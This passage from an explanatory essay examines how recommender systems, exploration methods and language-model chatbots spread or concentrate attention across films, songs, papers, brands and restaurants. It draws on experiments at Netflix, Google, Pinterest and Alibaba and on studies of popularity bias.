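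Viewers found more titles they liked, but the average title they played didn't suit them better. The shares of plays that lasted 30 minutes or earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, probably because people played more titles and their later picks generally suit them less well. The researchers couldn't establish whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches than the ones they replaced.

These gains came from about two months of work on a system that was already good. The number of days on which people watched something rose by 0.21%, about a twentieth of the 4% that Zielnicki and colleagues estimate Netflix would lose if it went back to matrix factorisation.

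### Why the middle gained

To explain the shift, Aridor and colleagues propose a model with three titles: a superstar, a middle title and a tail title. The recommender tries to identify each user's favourite and recommends the superstar when it fails. A recommendation makes any title more attractive.

Suppose 50% of users like the superstar best, 35% the middle title and 15% the tail title. An improvement to the recommender raises the chance of recognising fans of the middle title from 60% to 70%, and fans of the tail title from 10% to 12%.

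| Title | Users who like it best | Recommendations before | Recommendations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 50% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Middle | 35% | 21.0% | 24.5% |
| Tail | 15% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The superstar gets far more recommendations than it has fans, and the improvement removes some of that excess. Total viewing rises because some fans of the middle title would have watched nothing if the system had offered them the superstar.

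The model assumes, rather than proves, that the middle gains most. In the earlier example of a simplified recommender, this happens because the superstar already reaches its fans, while the tail has too little data and too few fans for a modest improvement to matter. With a much more precise system, the middle would eventually have little left to gain and the tail would benefit most, so the shift towards the middle may not last as recommenders improve.

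This result goes against Bar-Isaac and colleagues' prediction that easier search would squeeze the middle, which assumed that consumers examine products at random.

All six researchers worked for Netflix during the project, and the company has an interest in showing that its recommender serves viewers well. The direction of the shift is still convincing because the experiment was large and randomized. It is less certain that the result applies to other markets, because Netflix chooses professionally made titles for its catalogue. The experiment also compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show what would happen without a recommender.

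### How much viewing recommendations cause

The estimate that recommendations drive 80% of Netflix viewing seems to date from a 2015 article. Aridor and colleagues cite that article alongside viewing hours for 2026. Calvano and colleagues caution that such figures may overstate how much recommendations steer people, because people would have chosen some of the same titles anyway.

In Zielnicki and colleagues' model, filling the recommended slots at random would cut engagement by 16%, far less than 80%. People could still search, and the row of unfinished titles would remain.

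People are more likely to watch a title after Netflix recommends it to them than an average person is without a recommendation. In the same model, about 51% of this gap exists because those viewers were already more likely to watch. Another 7% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone, and 42% comes from choosing people on whom it has an unusually large effect.

### Evidence that recommenders concentrate attention

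In Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, the comparison is with a market that has no recommendations. Their simplest model has two products. Without recommendations, each buyer picks product A with probability *p*. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more, and buyers accept the suggestion with probability *r*. A's share of sales settles at one of two values:

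*p*(1 − *r*) + *r* if A stays ahead, or *p*(1 − *r*) if B does

If *p* is 70% and *r* is 50%, A ends with 85% of sales in about 73% of histories and 35% in the rest. Early bad luck can therefore make the product most people prefer lose permanently. With these preferences, that can happen only if buyers accept more than about 29% of the suggestions. Below that level, A always wins, and its share is larger than people's preferences alone would give it.

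Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 consumers and 50 products with actual recommendation algorithms. Consumers at first knew mainly the mainstream products and a few that suited their own taste. A recommendation made them permanently aware of a product and briefly made it more tempting. One algorithm recommended the product that similar customers had bought most. Another divided those purchases by the product's total sales to reduce the advantage of popular products.

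Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, simulated a recommender based on matrix factorisation and compared it with a market in which people search for products one by one, at a cost. The table shows how much the results of these studies depend on what the recommender is compared with.

| Study | Recommender | Alternative | Concentration with the recommender |
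|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar | What similar customers bought | No recommendations | Gini 0.81 instead of 0.72 |
| Fleder and Hosanagar | Same, holding back hits | No recommendations | Gini 0.74 instead of 0.72 |
| Fleder and Hosanagar | What similar customers bought | List of five bestsellers | Gini 0.82 instead of 0.85 |
| Calzolari and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Individual search | HHI 100 to 215% higher |
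| Aridor and colleagues | Improving Netflix system | Frozen Netflix system | HHI of plays 1.2% lower |

These findings are compatible. A recommender can concentrate attention compared with a market where people search alone, and a better recommender can undo part of that concentration. However, few people would search a large catalogue alone. If they would otherwise follow a bestseller list, even a crude personalised system may spread attention.

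In Calzolari and colleagues' simulations, products with mainstream characteristics gained the most, and niche products lost 16 to 38% of their market share. Retraining the recommender on data it had influenced made little difference. Most of the concentration came from how the algorithm estimates tastes from sparse data. This fits the noise explanation and suggests that breaking the retraining loop would not be enough to remove popularity bias.

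More concentration did not leave users worse off in these simulations. When prices were fixed, as under a subscription, users gained 1 to 6% because they found better matches and searched less. When sellers could set prices, they charged more, which offset most of the gain from better matches.

A model of the recorded music industry by Schnidman (2025) suggests that personalisation matters more to listeners than an even spread of attention. Recommendations based only on popularity would create a superstar effect and cut consumer welfare by 13%. Random recommendations would cut it by 4%, partly because fewer songs would enter the market.

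### Different algorithms, opposite results

Two simulations from 2026 show how much the spread of attention depends on the ranking rule. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues simulated a social network of 1,000 users over 30 days. All posts were equally good. Each feed showed 12 recent posts, and users reacted to one of them at random.

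| Ranking rule | Posts that appeared in any feed | Gini coefficient of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Most reactions and comments first | 1.8% | 0.99 |
| Newest first | 38.5% | 0.68 |
| Posts liked by similar users | 99.4% | 0.20 |

Under the popularity rule, posts' ranking by early engagement matched their ranking by later exposure almost perfectly within two hours (a rank correlation of 0.98). Because users reacted at random, all of this concentration was arbitrary. Collaborative filtering did well partly because it gave different users different lists and left out posts they had already seen. The random reactions also meant there were no shared tastes for it to amplify. On a real platform, many people like the same things, so it would probably spread attention less evenly.

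In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of choices, starting from real Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. They used eight recommendation algorithms, retrained them every month, and varied how often people followed the recommendations.

On the Amazon data, one algorithm sent new purchases almost entirely to the top items. It concentrated purchases the most, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Another algorithm, which recommends items that often occur together with a user's earlier choices, also helped moderately popular and niche items. On the Last.fm data, all the algorithms changed concentration much less. A finding about one algorithm in one market is therefore weak evidence about recommenders in general.

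### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

People often feel that recommendations have broadened their taste, and they can be right even when total attention becomes more concentrated. Suppose 100 people each listen to a single, different artist. A recommender then introduces everyone to the same two additional artists, and each person divides their time equally among the three. Everyone now hears more artists than before, but two artists receive two-thirds of all listening time.

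| Recommendations | Artists per person | Share of plays for the top two artists | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 0.01 |
| The same two new artists for everyone | 3 | 67% | 0.22 |
| Two of the other people's artists, spread evenly | 3 | 2% | 0.01 |

In the second row, each listener hears three times as many artists, but two thirds of all listening goes to the same two artists. Each listener sees only their own history, which looks identical in the second and third rows.

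Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation produced a milder version of this pattern. With the algorithm that limited recommendations of popular products, the average consumer bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67, but total sales became more concentrated, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.72 to 0.74. The simpler algorithm reduced the variety of both individual purchases and total sales. Netflix's improvements led each person to play more different titles and made total plays less concentrated.

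The variety in each person's consumption may also change over time. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, people who followed more recommendations generally divided their consumption more evenly among the items they used. But everyone's consumption became less even over the months, at every rate of following recommendations, apparently including zero, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The model of independent choice probably contributed, because it drew 40% of the options from a person's own past favourites and another 40% from items popular with everyone.

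The measure is also limited because it shows only how evenly people divide their consumption among items they already use, so it can improve without anyone discovering something new. On Last.fm, one algorithm made individual listening more even, but hardly any artist gained new listeners.

### Catalogues where most works have no data

Netflix has about 7,000 titles, but Calzolari and colleagues put Spotify's catalogue at 90 million songs and YouTube's at 26 billion videos. Aridor and colleagues expect their result to extend to music, books and social media if the system already matches hits to their fans reliably and middling works attract enough data for better algorithms to use. Those conditions probably hold for established musicians and authors, but not for most generated works.

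How much people watch or listen limits the number of works that a collaborative filter can recommend well, regardless of how many works exist. Suppose the system needs 1,000 plays of a song to predict who would like it, and the audience plays songs a billion times a month. At most a million songs can reach 1,000 plays in a month. That is half of a catalogue of two million songs, but only 0.5% of a catalogue of 200 million. The real number would be lower because hits take up many of the plays.

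Generated works that draw attention away from other works can also weaken the data about those works. In the earlier example, data three times as precise led the system to recommend the middling film to Ann. If new films then took away nine tenths of the data about every existing film, the middling film's estimate would fall to 5.69 while the hit's would be 6.73, so the system would recommend the hit to Ann again, despite the better algorithm. If nobody watched the new films, the existing films would keep their data and the system would still recommend the middling film.

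Many generated works therefore seem likely to join a tail of works that better recommendations barely reach. That tail was half of the catalogue in the Netflix experiment and could be nearly all of the catalogue on an open platform. Attention could still spread more evenly among the works above the tail as algorithms improve.

Dunivin and Smaldino (2025) argue in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* that academic search engines such as Google Scholar rely too heavily on citations, so researchers keep finding and citing the same papers. They propose letting users reduce the weight given to popularity in each search, or adding some randomness to the results. They present no measurements of their own, and showing fewer popular papers would also leave researchers with more weak ones to sift through. That may be worthwhile for a researcher looking for an overlooked method,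 but not for one looking for the standard reference.

Content-based filtering can partly make up for missing data. To predict demand for titles that Netflix doesn't have yet, Zielnicki and colleagues extended their model with descriptions based partly on human labels. AI models can cheaply describe tens of thousands of new tracks a day, which is more than people can label. These descriptions help a recommender find the right listeners for a song. They are less useful for choosing among hundreds of generated ballads with the same tempo, key and mood, because somebody still has to listen to each one to find out how much people enjoy it.

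## The cost of finding good work that nobody has tried

The responses of a song's first listeners help the curator decide whether to show it to anyone else, but those listeners use part of the attention budget on something that will probably disappoint them. Showing works of unknown quality to learn how good they are is called exploration, and the attention it takes depends on how many listeners the curator needs to judge each work.

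### How many trial plays a song needs

Suppose 12% of listeners save one song and 10% save another. After 100 plays each, the better song still has fewer saves nearly 30% of the time. The number of plays each song needs for a reliable comparison is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two save rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 plays per song.

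Testing each of the nearly 90,000 generated tracks that Deezer receives a day this thoroughly would take some 345 million plays, or 17 million hours of listening every day at three minutes per play. Comparing each song with a known standard of 10%, instead of with another untested song, would roughly halve the number of plays. The size of the difference the test must detect matters far more. Telling 20% from 10% takes only about 200 plays per song, while telling 11% from 10% takes about 14,700.

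Most weak songs are much worse than the good ones, so a curator can drop them early. Suppose 81,000 of the 90,000 tracks have a save rate of 2%, 8,100 have 10% and 900 have 12%. The curator tests them in three stages.

| Stage | Tracks | Plays for each | Total plays | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 100 | 9.0 million | At least 5 saves |
| 2 | 12,900 | 400 | 5.2 million | At least 50 saves in all 500 plays |
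| 3 | 5,000 | 3,340 | 16.7 million | – |

The total is about 31 million plays, less than a tenth of the original number, but about 70 of the 900 best songs drop out through bad luck. Even so, 31 million plays is a lot of listening for one day's uploads.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing*, tried staged elimination on Glance, a service that shows content cards on phone lock screens. Glance's staff produce hundreds of cards an hour, each lasting at most 48 hours. With staged elimination, users clicked 7.48% more often than with Glance's existing neural-network recommender. In simulations with the service's data, three or four stages worked much better than one or two when there were few users for each card.

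The same researchers proved that when new works arrive quickly enough relative to the audience, no method can make the average loss from not knowing which are good shrink faster than 1/√*n*. Here *n* is the number of times the service can show something in each period. Halving the loss therefore takes at least about four times the audience.

### A simple bandit rule

Staged tests keep exploration separate from exploitation (showing the works that have done best so far). A bandit rule chooses between the two each time it picks a work to show. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payouts.

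Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe a rule that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses. It gives each work a bonus that shrinks as more people see it:

score = estimated success rate + *a* / √(1 + *b* × times shown)

In this example, *a* is 10 percentage points and *b* is 0.01.

| Song | Plays | Estimated save rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 9,900 | 10% | 1 | 11 |
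| Little known | 300 | 7% | 5 | 12 |
| New | 0 | 5% (a guess) | 10 | 15 |

The rule plays the song with the highest score, records the response, recalculates and repeats. The new song goes first. If only 4% of its first 300 listeners save it, its score falls to 9, and the little-known song gets about 225 more plays before its score also drops below 11. But if 12% of listeners save the new song, its score after 300 plays is 17, and it eventually replaces the established one. Weak songs lose exposure after a few hundred plays, without anyone setting a fixed test length.

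*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's system for new works, which uses a different method, Thompson sampling. For each work, the system draws a random success rate from the range that fits the data so far, and it shortlists the works with the highest draws. A work with little data sometimes gets a high draw and therefore a trial, while the draw for a work with a long record is always close to that record.

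### Why people leave the testing to others

A new song is usually worse than an established favourite, so each listener does better by waiting for someone else to try it. If everyone waits, nobody finds the new songs that are better. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows that publishing all past results doesn't solve this problem and that a curator can do better by withholding some of them.

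In one example, a familiar work is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, with an average of 2, and a second work anything from −5 to 5, with an average of 0. People arrive one at a time, and each work has the same value for everyone. The first person tries the familiar work. If the second person learns what it was worth, they try the second work only if that value was below 0, which happens a sixth of the time. Otherwise nobody ever tries the second work, even though it might be worth 5.

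Now suppose the curator keeps the result private and recommends the second work whenever the familiar one was worth less than 1. Someone who gets this recommendation knows only that the familiar work is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The second work is also worth 0 on average, so they lose nothing by following the advice. This policy doubles the chance that someone tests the second work, to a third.

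The third person is easier to recruit as a tester, because a recommendation of the second work may now mean that the previous person tested it and found it better. That possibility makes the advice valuable enough that the curator can sometimes recommend the work just to test it. The table shows how often the curator can do this before people would do better to ignore the advice.

| Person | Tests the second work if the familiar one was worth | Chance that someone has tested it by then |
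|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 1.00 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.00 to 2.46 | 58% |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 76% |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 91% |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5.00 | 100% |

These thresholds follow from Kremer and colleagues' condition, although their worked example has a higher threshold for the third person and finishes with the fourth. Either way, only a handful of people take the risk of testing, however large the audience is, and everyone after them gets the better work.

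In this model, people keep trusting the curator even when they know exactly how it works, because its advice never leaves them worse off on average. Kremer and colleagues cite the navigation app Waze, whose president admitted that it sometimes sends drivers down a road because it has no information about that road. Waze has to do this sparingly or drivers will stop using it.

The right amount of testing also changes over time. In *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018), the curator over-recommends a new product to a fraction of users. It does this very little just after release, then more often, and stops once the evidence looks bad enough. A recommendation on the first day isn't credible because the curator can hardly have learned anything yet, whereas a later one could plausibly rest on other people's good experiences.

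The abstract of Hörner's Microsoft talk, *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, adds that full openness may be best after all if people can choose when to receive a recommendation. They could wait until the testing is over.

In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the curator shows each person the real outcomes of some earlier users, chosen in advance, so people don't have to trust a bare recommendation. Early users are in separate groups and see only their own group's results. Some groups happen to get poor results from the favourite and try something else, and later users see the results of many groups.

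People scrolling through a feed are easier to recruit as testers than the careful reasoners in these models, because they often don't know that a video is being tested and can skip it within seconds. If a curator abuses this, people may gradually use the service less without complaining.

### What happens when platforms guarantee exposure

Ordinary experiments can't measure how exploration affects new works, because if one group of users discovers a good video, the recommender soon shows it to the comparison group too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues therefore divided both the users and the videos of a Google short-video platform, presumably YouTube, so that each group of users could see only its own share of the videos. For one group, the platform reserved slots for new and little-watched videos.

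The researchers counted a video's successes only after it had lost its reserved exposure. Within three months, about 50% more videos in the group with reserved slots passed 10,000 positive interactions, and the increase was similar at one million and ten million. So exploration found future hits as well as modest successes. Some of the increase came from creators in that group making more videos that did well. Total viewing can hardly have risen by half, so the additional hits must have taken much of their audience from other videos.

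Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether viewers gain from a larger pool of successful videos. Fewer of these users were active and satisfied each day, according to a model that predicts survey answers. The loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of discoverable videos. This supports exploration only indirectly, because the experiment removed existing videos instead of adding new ones, and the benefit of adding more may level off.

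Viewers can lose little at first when a platform shows them untried work. In a month-long experiment by Wang and colleagues, giving one slot to new and little-watched works reduced total time on the platform by 0.12%, while time spent on small creators' work rose by 5.5%. A month may be too short to see the full effect on viewers. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

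Reserved slots work best when they are divided unequally among new works. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, point out that some works would succeed without a trial, while others would fail however long the trial lasted. Their system at Google predicts how much exposure a work needs before the main recommender can take over. It gives less exposure to works with poor prospects, and less still if the number of new works grows faster than the audience, as it would in a flood of generated works.

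Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gives new products exposure in stages, as Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *AliBoost*. A product gets more exposure if its click rate beats the average for its category by a set margin, which rises at each stage. Otherwise, it leaves the programme. With the programme, the share of new products that had fewer than 10 views a day a month after launch fell from 41.1% to 24.5%.

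In a Pinterest experiment, one group of users saw no content created after the experiment began. Another group saw new content but lost an equally large random part of the catalogue. New content led to more successful visits, and this advantage grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere from 2024 to 2025. The number of content providers above a set share of engagement roughly doubled. Gudmundsson and colleagues credit their exploration system, though a comparison between years can't rule out that the new content itself got better.

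Much of Pinterest's improvement came from making its models less biased against new works, which reduces the need for deliberate exploration. For example, engineers randomly hid data about past engagement during training, so the ranking model learned to rely more on an image's content. On one part of the site, better ranking features of this kind raised engagement with under-explored content by 18.5%, while the simple bonus rule raised it by 3.1%.

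Guaranteed exposure also changes what people make. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) treats it as a way to persuade new creators to work on quality, since they benefit from that effort only if someone sees the result. With generated works, it could instead reward volume. If a music service guaranteed 100 plays to every track and paid a third of a cent per play, each upload would earn 33 cents. Anyone who could generate a track for less would profit from uploading as many as possible, however bad they were. A service could prevent this by limiting how many tracks per maker get guaranteed plays, or by not paying for those plays.

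### Judging a work before it has an audience

The best argument for AI curators is that they could do much of this testing without using anyone's time. A model can process every new song or manuscript in full, which no team of editors could do. If its scores predicted what people like, work by unknown creators would be judged on its merits, and success would depend less on early luck.

Husain and Herremans (2026), in *APEX*, trained a model on the sound of about 211,000 songs from the song generators Suno and Udio, then used it to predict the popularity of songs outside the training data. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.35 with streams and 0.41 with likes, so sound accounted for roughly 12% and 17% of the variation in the two popularity scores.

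They also used the model's scores to predict which of two songs made from the same prompt a person would prefer, testing on songs from generators that were not in the training data. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two outcomes. The AUC was 0.69 for instrumental music but only 0.56 for songs with vocals.

Even a score that only weakly predicts a song's appeal can save a lot of listening. The table shows how many of the best 1% of songs a curator would find by testing only those with the highest scores, assuming that scores and true appeal both follow a bell curve.

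| Share of songs tested | Best songs found, correlation 0.35 | Best songs found, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 85% |
| 1% | 7% | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.35, the curator can skip the lower-scoring half of songs and lose about a sixth of the best ones. But if it promotes only the 1% with the highest scores, it misses 93% of the best songs. Present scores are therefore much more useful for deciding which songs to test first than for identifying the best ones.

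The score's true correlation with appeal may be higher than 0.35, because streams partly reflect luck. In Music Lab's sorted worlds, the correlation between a song's intrinsic appeal and its success was only 0.56. If the same were true of these generated songs, and the score predicted streams only through appeal, its correlation with appeal would be 0.35 / 0.56, or about 0.63. But Husain and Herremans excluded songs with no streams, which are the ones a curator most needs help with.

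Information about a work can predict its popularity better than its sound can. In *Predicting Audio Popularity*, El Hadi, Elbari and colleagues (2026) sorted about 18,000 short music clips from the sharing site Freesound by number of downloads and by rating. Tags, descriptions and other metadata predicted downloads better than the best set of acoustic features did (an F1 score of 0.74 versus 0.66, where 1 is perfect). For ratings, the acoustic features did better (0.64 versus 0.51). This suggests that metadata help explain which clips people try, while sound helps explain which ones they enjoy. However, the metadata seem to have included listeners' comments, which a new clip doesn't have.

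No single score can predict individual reactions well when people disagree. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared pairs of stories by AI models. Two readers agreed 53.8% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured agreement about writing quality on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers with graduate training in creative writing reached 0.41, while other college-educated readers reached only 0.08. A score that matched the trained readers' judgments could therefore be a poor guide for most of the audience.

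Matching content to each person avoids part of this problem. *VCG* (2026) reports a four-week test on a shopping site's video feed that had almost no viewing data. Matching by content raised the number of videos watched at least halfway by 50%, plus or minus 28 points. The gain is much smaller where a good recommender already exists. On a short-video platform with about 100 million users, adding a model that interprets the videos themselves raised watch time by 0.53%, according to *NEXT* (2026).

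A content score works best as a first guess that listeners can overrule. Pinterest combines the two in its selection of new works:

estimate = (*N* × predicted rate + successes) / (*N* + times shown)

*N* is the number of real responses that the prediction counts for. If the model predicts a save rate of 5% and *N* is 100, a song that gets 36 saves in its first 300 plays has an estimate of 41/400, or about 10%. The wrong prediction soon stops mattering if the song gets those 300 plays. But if the curator uses the score to decide which songs get a trial, it gets no data to correct its mistakes about the songs it rejects. Google's system therefore reserves some exposure for works that it predicts will do poorly.

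A work's success depends partly on things a model can't detect from the work itself, such as whether a listener's friends will be talking about a recording next week or whether the singer is about to become famous. A model learns from works that people have already judged, so it has little basis for scoring a new style. Language models used as judges also have their own biases.

Makers can also learn to produce whatever scores well. Someone with a song generator and access to a similar scoring model could make 1,000 songs and upload only the one with the highest score. Husain and Herremans suggest using their popularity score to train music generators. If many makers target the score, most new songs will score highly, and the curator will again need listeners to tell them apart.

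## Which works language models recommend

A chatbot asked to recommend a novel usually relies on what people have already written about novels, although a language model can read a new one in full. The chatbot may produce titles from memory, search the web and summarise the results, or rank candidates that another system supplies. Many assistants combine these methods, and famous works have an advantage in all of them.

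### Titles recalled from training

A language model writes a title piece by piece, and titles that appeared often in its training text are more probable. Suppose that, for some request, one novel has a probability of 40%, another 35% and a third 25%. A chatbot that draws titles in these proportions recommends all three novels across many users, while one that always gives the most probable title recommends the first novel to everyone who makes that request.

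*Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* measures this effect in a model trained on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese news site Nikkei Online. For each of 193,815 article titles, the model produced the most probable next title. Readers' most common next choices included 101,026 different articles, but the model produced only 20,689 distinct titles. One garbled headline made up 13% of its output.

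Some of the variety in readers' choices was chance, because the most common next article after a little-read one is whatever one or two people happened to click. But repetition in the training data also seems to matter. The model reproduced frequent titles more exactly, and it gave the titles it reproduced well in response to more prompts, though these correlations were moderate (0.2 to 0.3). Retraining on sessions in which no next title occurred twice nearly doubled the number of distinct titles the model gave, but cut correct predictions from 2,461 to 81. It also used only a hundredth of the data, so it can't show how much of the change came from removing repetition.

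### Papers that are already highly cited

The academic references that language models suggest can be compared directly with those people choose. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues found in 2025 that language models strongly favour highly cited papers when they generate reference lists.

In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues removed about 64,000 citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps from memory. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen for the same purpose. The difference was larger where the human authors had cited a paper to disagree with it or improve on it, because people often pick recent, little-known work for those purposes.

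The models also chose older papers. They could hardly avoid this, because all 1,746 citing papers appeared after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't know the newest research. They drew less on the citing authors' social circle than the authors did, which could help a researcher without connections, though mainly one whose work is already well known.

The size of the bias depends on the comparison. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the median real paper named by each of ten models had between 359 and 1,132 citations, roughly 4 to 20 times the field medians of 50 to 100. But human authors also prefer papers with more citations than the median, so this comparison overstates the bias that models add. Liu and colleagues' lower ratios better show what changes when a model chooses the references.

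### Search results and supplied candidates

Web search could help lesser-known works, because the chatbot then draws on current pages as well as its training data. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested this with brands on the Italian market. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. They repeated the questions, varied the description of the buyer, and switched search on or off, collecting 19,200 answers in total.

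The 20% of brands that people searched for most on Google appeared in answers 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Giving the systems web search didn't reduce this advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. The true advantage is probably larger, because the researchers included only brands that at least one system had named five times.

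One reason may be that the model writes its own search queries. When GPT-5.5 recommended one of the most popular travel brands, the name was already in its first query 45% of the time, before it had seen any results. For the least popular travel brands, the figure was 7%. The gap was much smaller in insurance, at 8% and 1%.

Popular brands might also sell better products. To separate the effect of the name from that of the product, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the brand and product names on one of them. That page's average rank, where 1 is best, fell from 3.21 with its real names to 3.65 with invented ones.

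The page's ranking did not differ measurably between a famous competitor's name and a little-known one, but it was better under either than under an invented brand. So when the model has already been given the candidates, the main disadvantage is having a name it has never seen, as a first-time author does. The penalty for an invented brand was less than half a place in a list of five, and some caution about an unknown seller may be reasonable. Still, the penalty means the cold-start problem can persist even when the model has a full description of the work.

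### Places in a short answer

A chatbot typically names a handful of options, with no second page of results. To count the options it never names, a researcher needs a complete list of those it could have recommended. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, compiled one for 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in two areas of Bali. The study's funder, Norly, sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection. Many in the industry expect a listing on the venue directory Foursquare to help, but Pitenin reported that it had no detectable benefit.

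The queries described eight kinds of customer, such as a couple planning a date or a remote worker looking for good wifi, in six wordings for each area. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity used web search to answer them 2,208 times in total. Their 9,791 recommendations went to only 689 venues, and the other 85.6% of the market got none. Even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% got none.

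If the same number of recommendations had been made at random, only about 13% of venues would have received none. But random recommendations would be useless to customers. The queries also covered just 16 combinations of customer and area, and more varied queries would surely have brought up more venues.

The most recommended venue received only 1.9% of recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%. The Gini coefficient was 0.67 among the recommended venues and 0.95 across the whole market. Randomness in the answers helped spread recommendations, but mostly among a few hundred venues. When the same system answered the same question twice, typically only 22 to 45% of the venues on the two lists combined appeared on both.

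Venues with their own websites were nearly twice as likely to be recommended as similar venues without one. Listed prices, more reviews and more mentions on the web also went with better chances of being recommended. Higher star ratings did not, although among recommended venues, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first. These are correlations, and a website may partly be a sign of a well-run business, but they suggest that quality matters mainly once there is enough written information about a venue for the system to find it. That information can also outlast the venue, and 93 recommendations were for places that had permanently closed.

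If books and songs follow the same pattern, an excellent novel that nobody has reviewed will rarely reach the stage where its quality could matter.

### Comparisons with other recommenders

Conventional recommenders also favour popular works, so a chatbot could still be an improvement. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, by giving them the histories of about 3,800 users from three datasets and asking for recommendations. The table shows how many recorded interactions the average recommended item had. Higher numbers mean more popular recommendations.

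| Recommender | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the most popular items | 138 | 348 | 182 |
| Most accurate collaborative filter | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| Items with similar attributes, such as genre | 7 | 88 | 24 |

GPT-4 looks less biased toward popular works than the collaborative filter and more biased than matching by attributes. But it recommended a narrower range of books than the collaborative filter, covering 1,004 of the 2,234 books compared with 1,888. A recommender can avoid the biggest hits and still give many people the same moderately popular books. The datasets may also miss some of GPT-4's bias, because a book that is famous on the web, where GPT-4 learned about it, can have few readers in a small dataset.

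Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, instead compared recommended films with the ones each user had already watched. This allows for the fact that some people like blockbusters. Their measure is

bias = average of log(popularity) for recommended films − average of log(popularity) for watched films

The logarithm keeps a few huge hits from dominating the average. Suppose someone has watched one film with 100 ratings and another with 9,900, and the model recommends two films with 3,000 ratings each. By the ordinary average, the recommendations are 40% less popular than the films the person has watched (3,000 ratings against 5,000). By the logarithmic measure, they are about three times as popular, because the geometric mean of 100 and 9,900 is about 995.

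| Recommender | Popularity relative to watched films | Users' held-out films: hit rate in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filter, similar films | 2.6 times | 28% |
| Collaborative filter, similar users | 1.9 times | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 times | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 times | 8% |
| GPT-4, told to avoid blockbusters | 0.4 times | 0.5% |

Three of the four language models that Lichtenberg and colleagues tested favoured hits less than either collaborative filter did, which is evidence against the idea that language models must favour hits more than other recommenders do. But these models were also much worse at predicting what people watched. The collaborative filters had an advantage because they could use everyone's histories, while the language models were given only one person's.

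*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) reports a similar weakness. Models inferred facts about a user's next item, such as its brand or director, with 78% accuracy, but their top-ranked item was the best match for the user's taste only 13% of the time. A chatbot with extensive knowledge of films may therefore still be poor at choosing one for a particular viewer.

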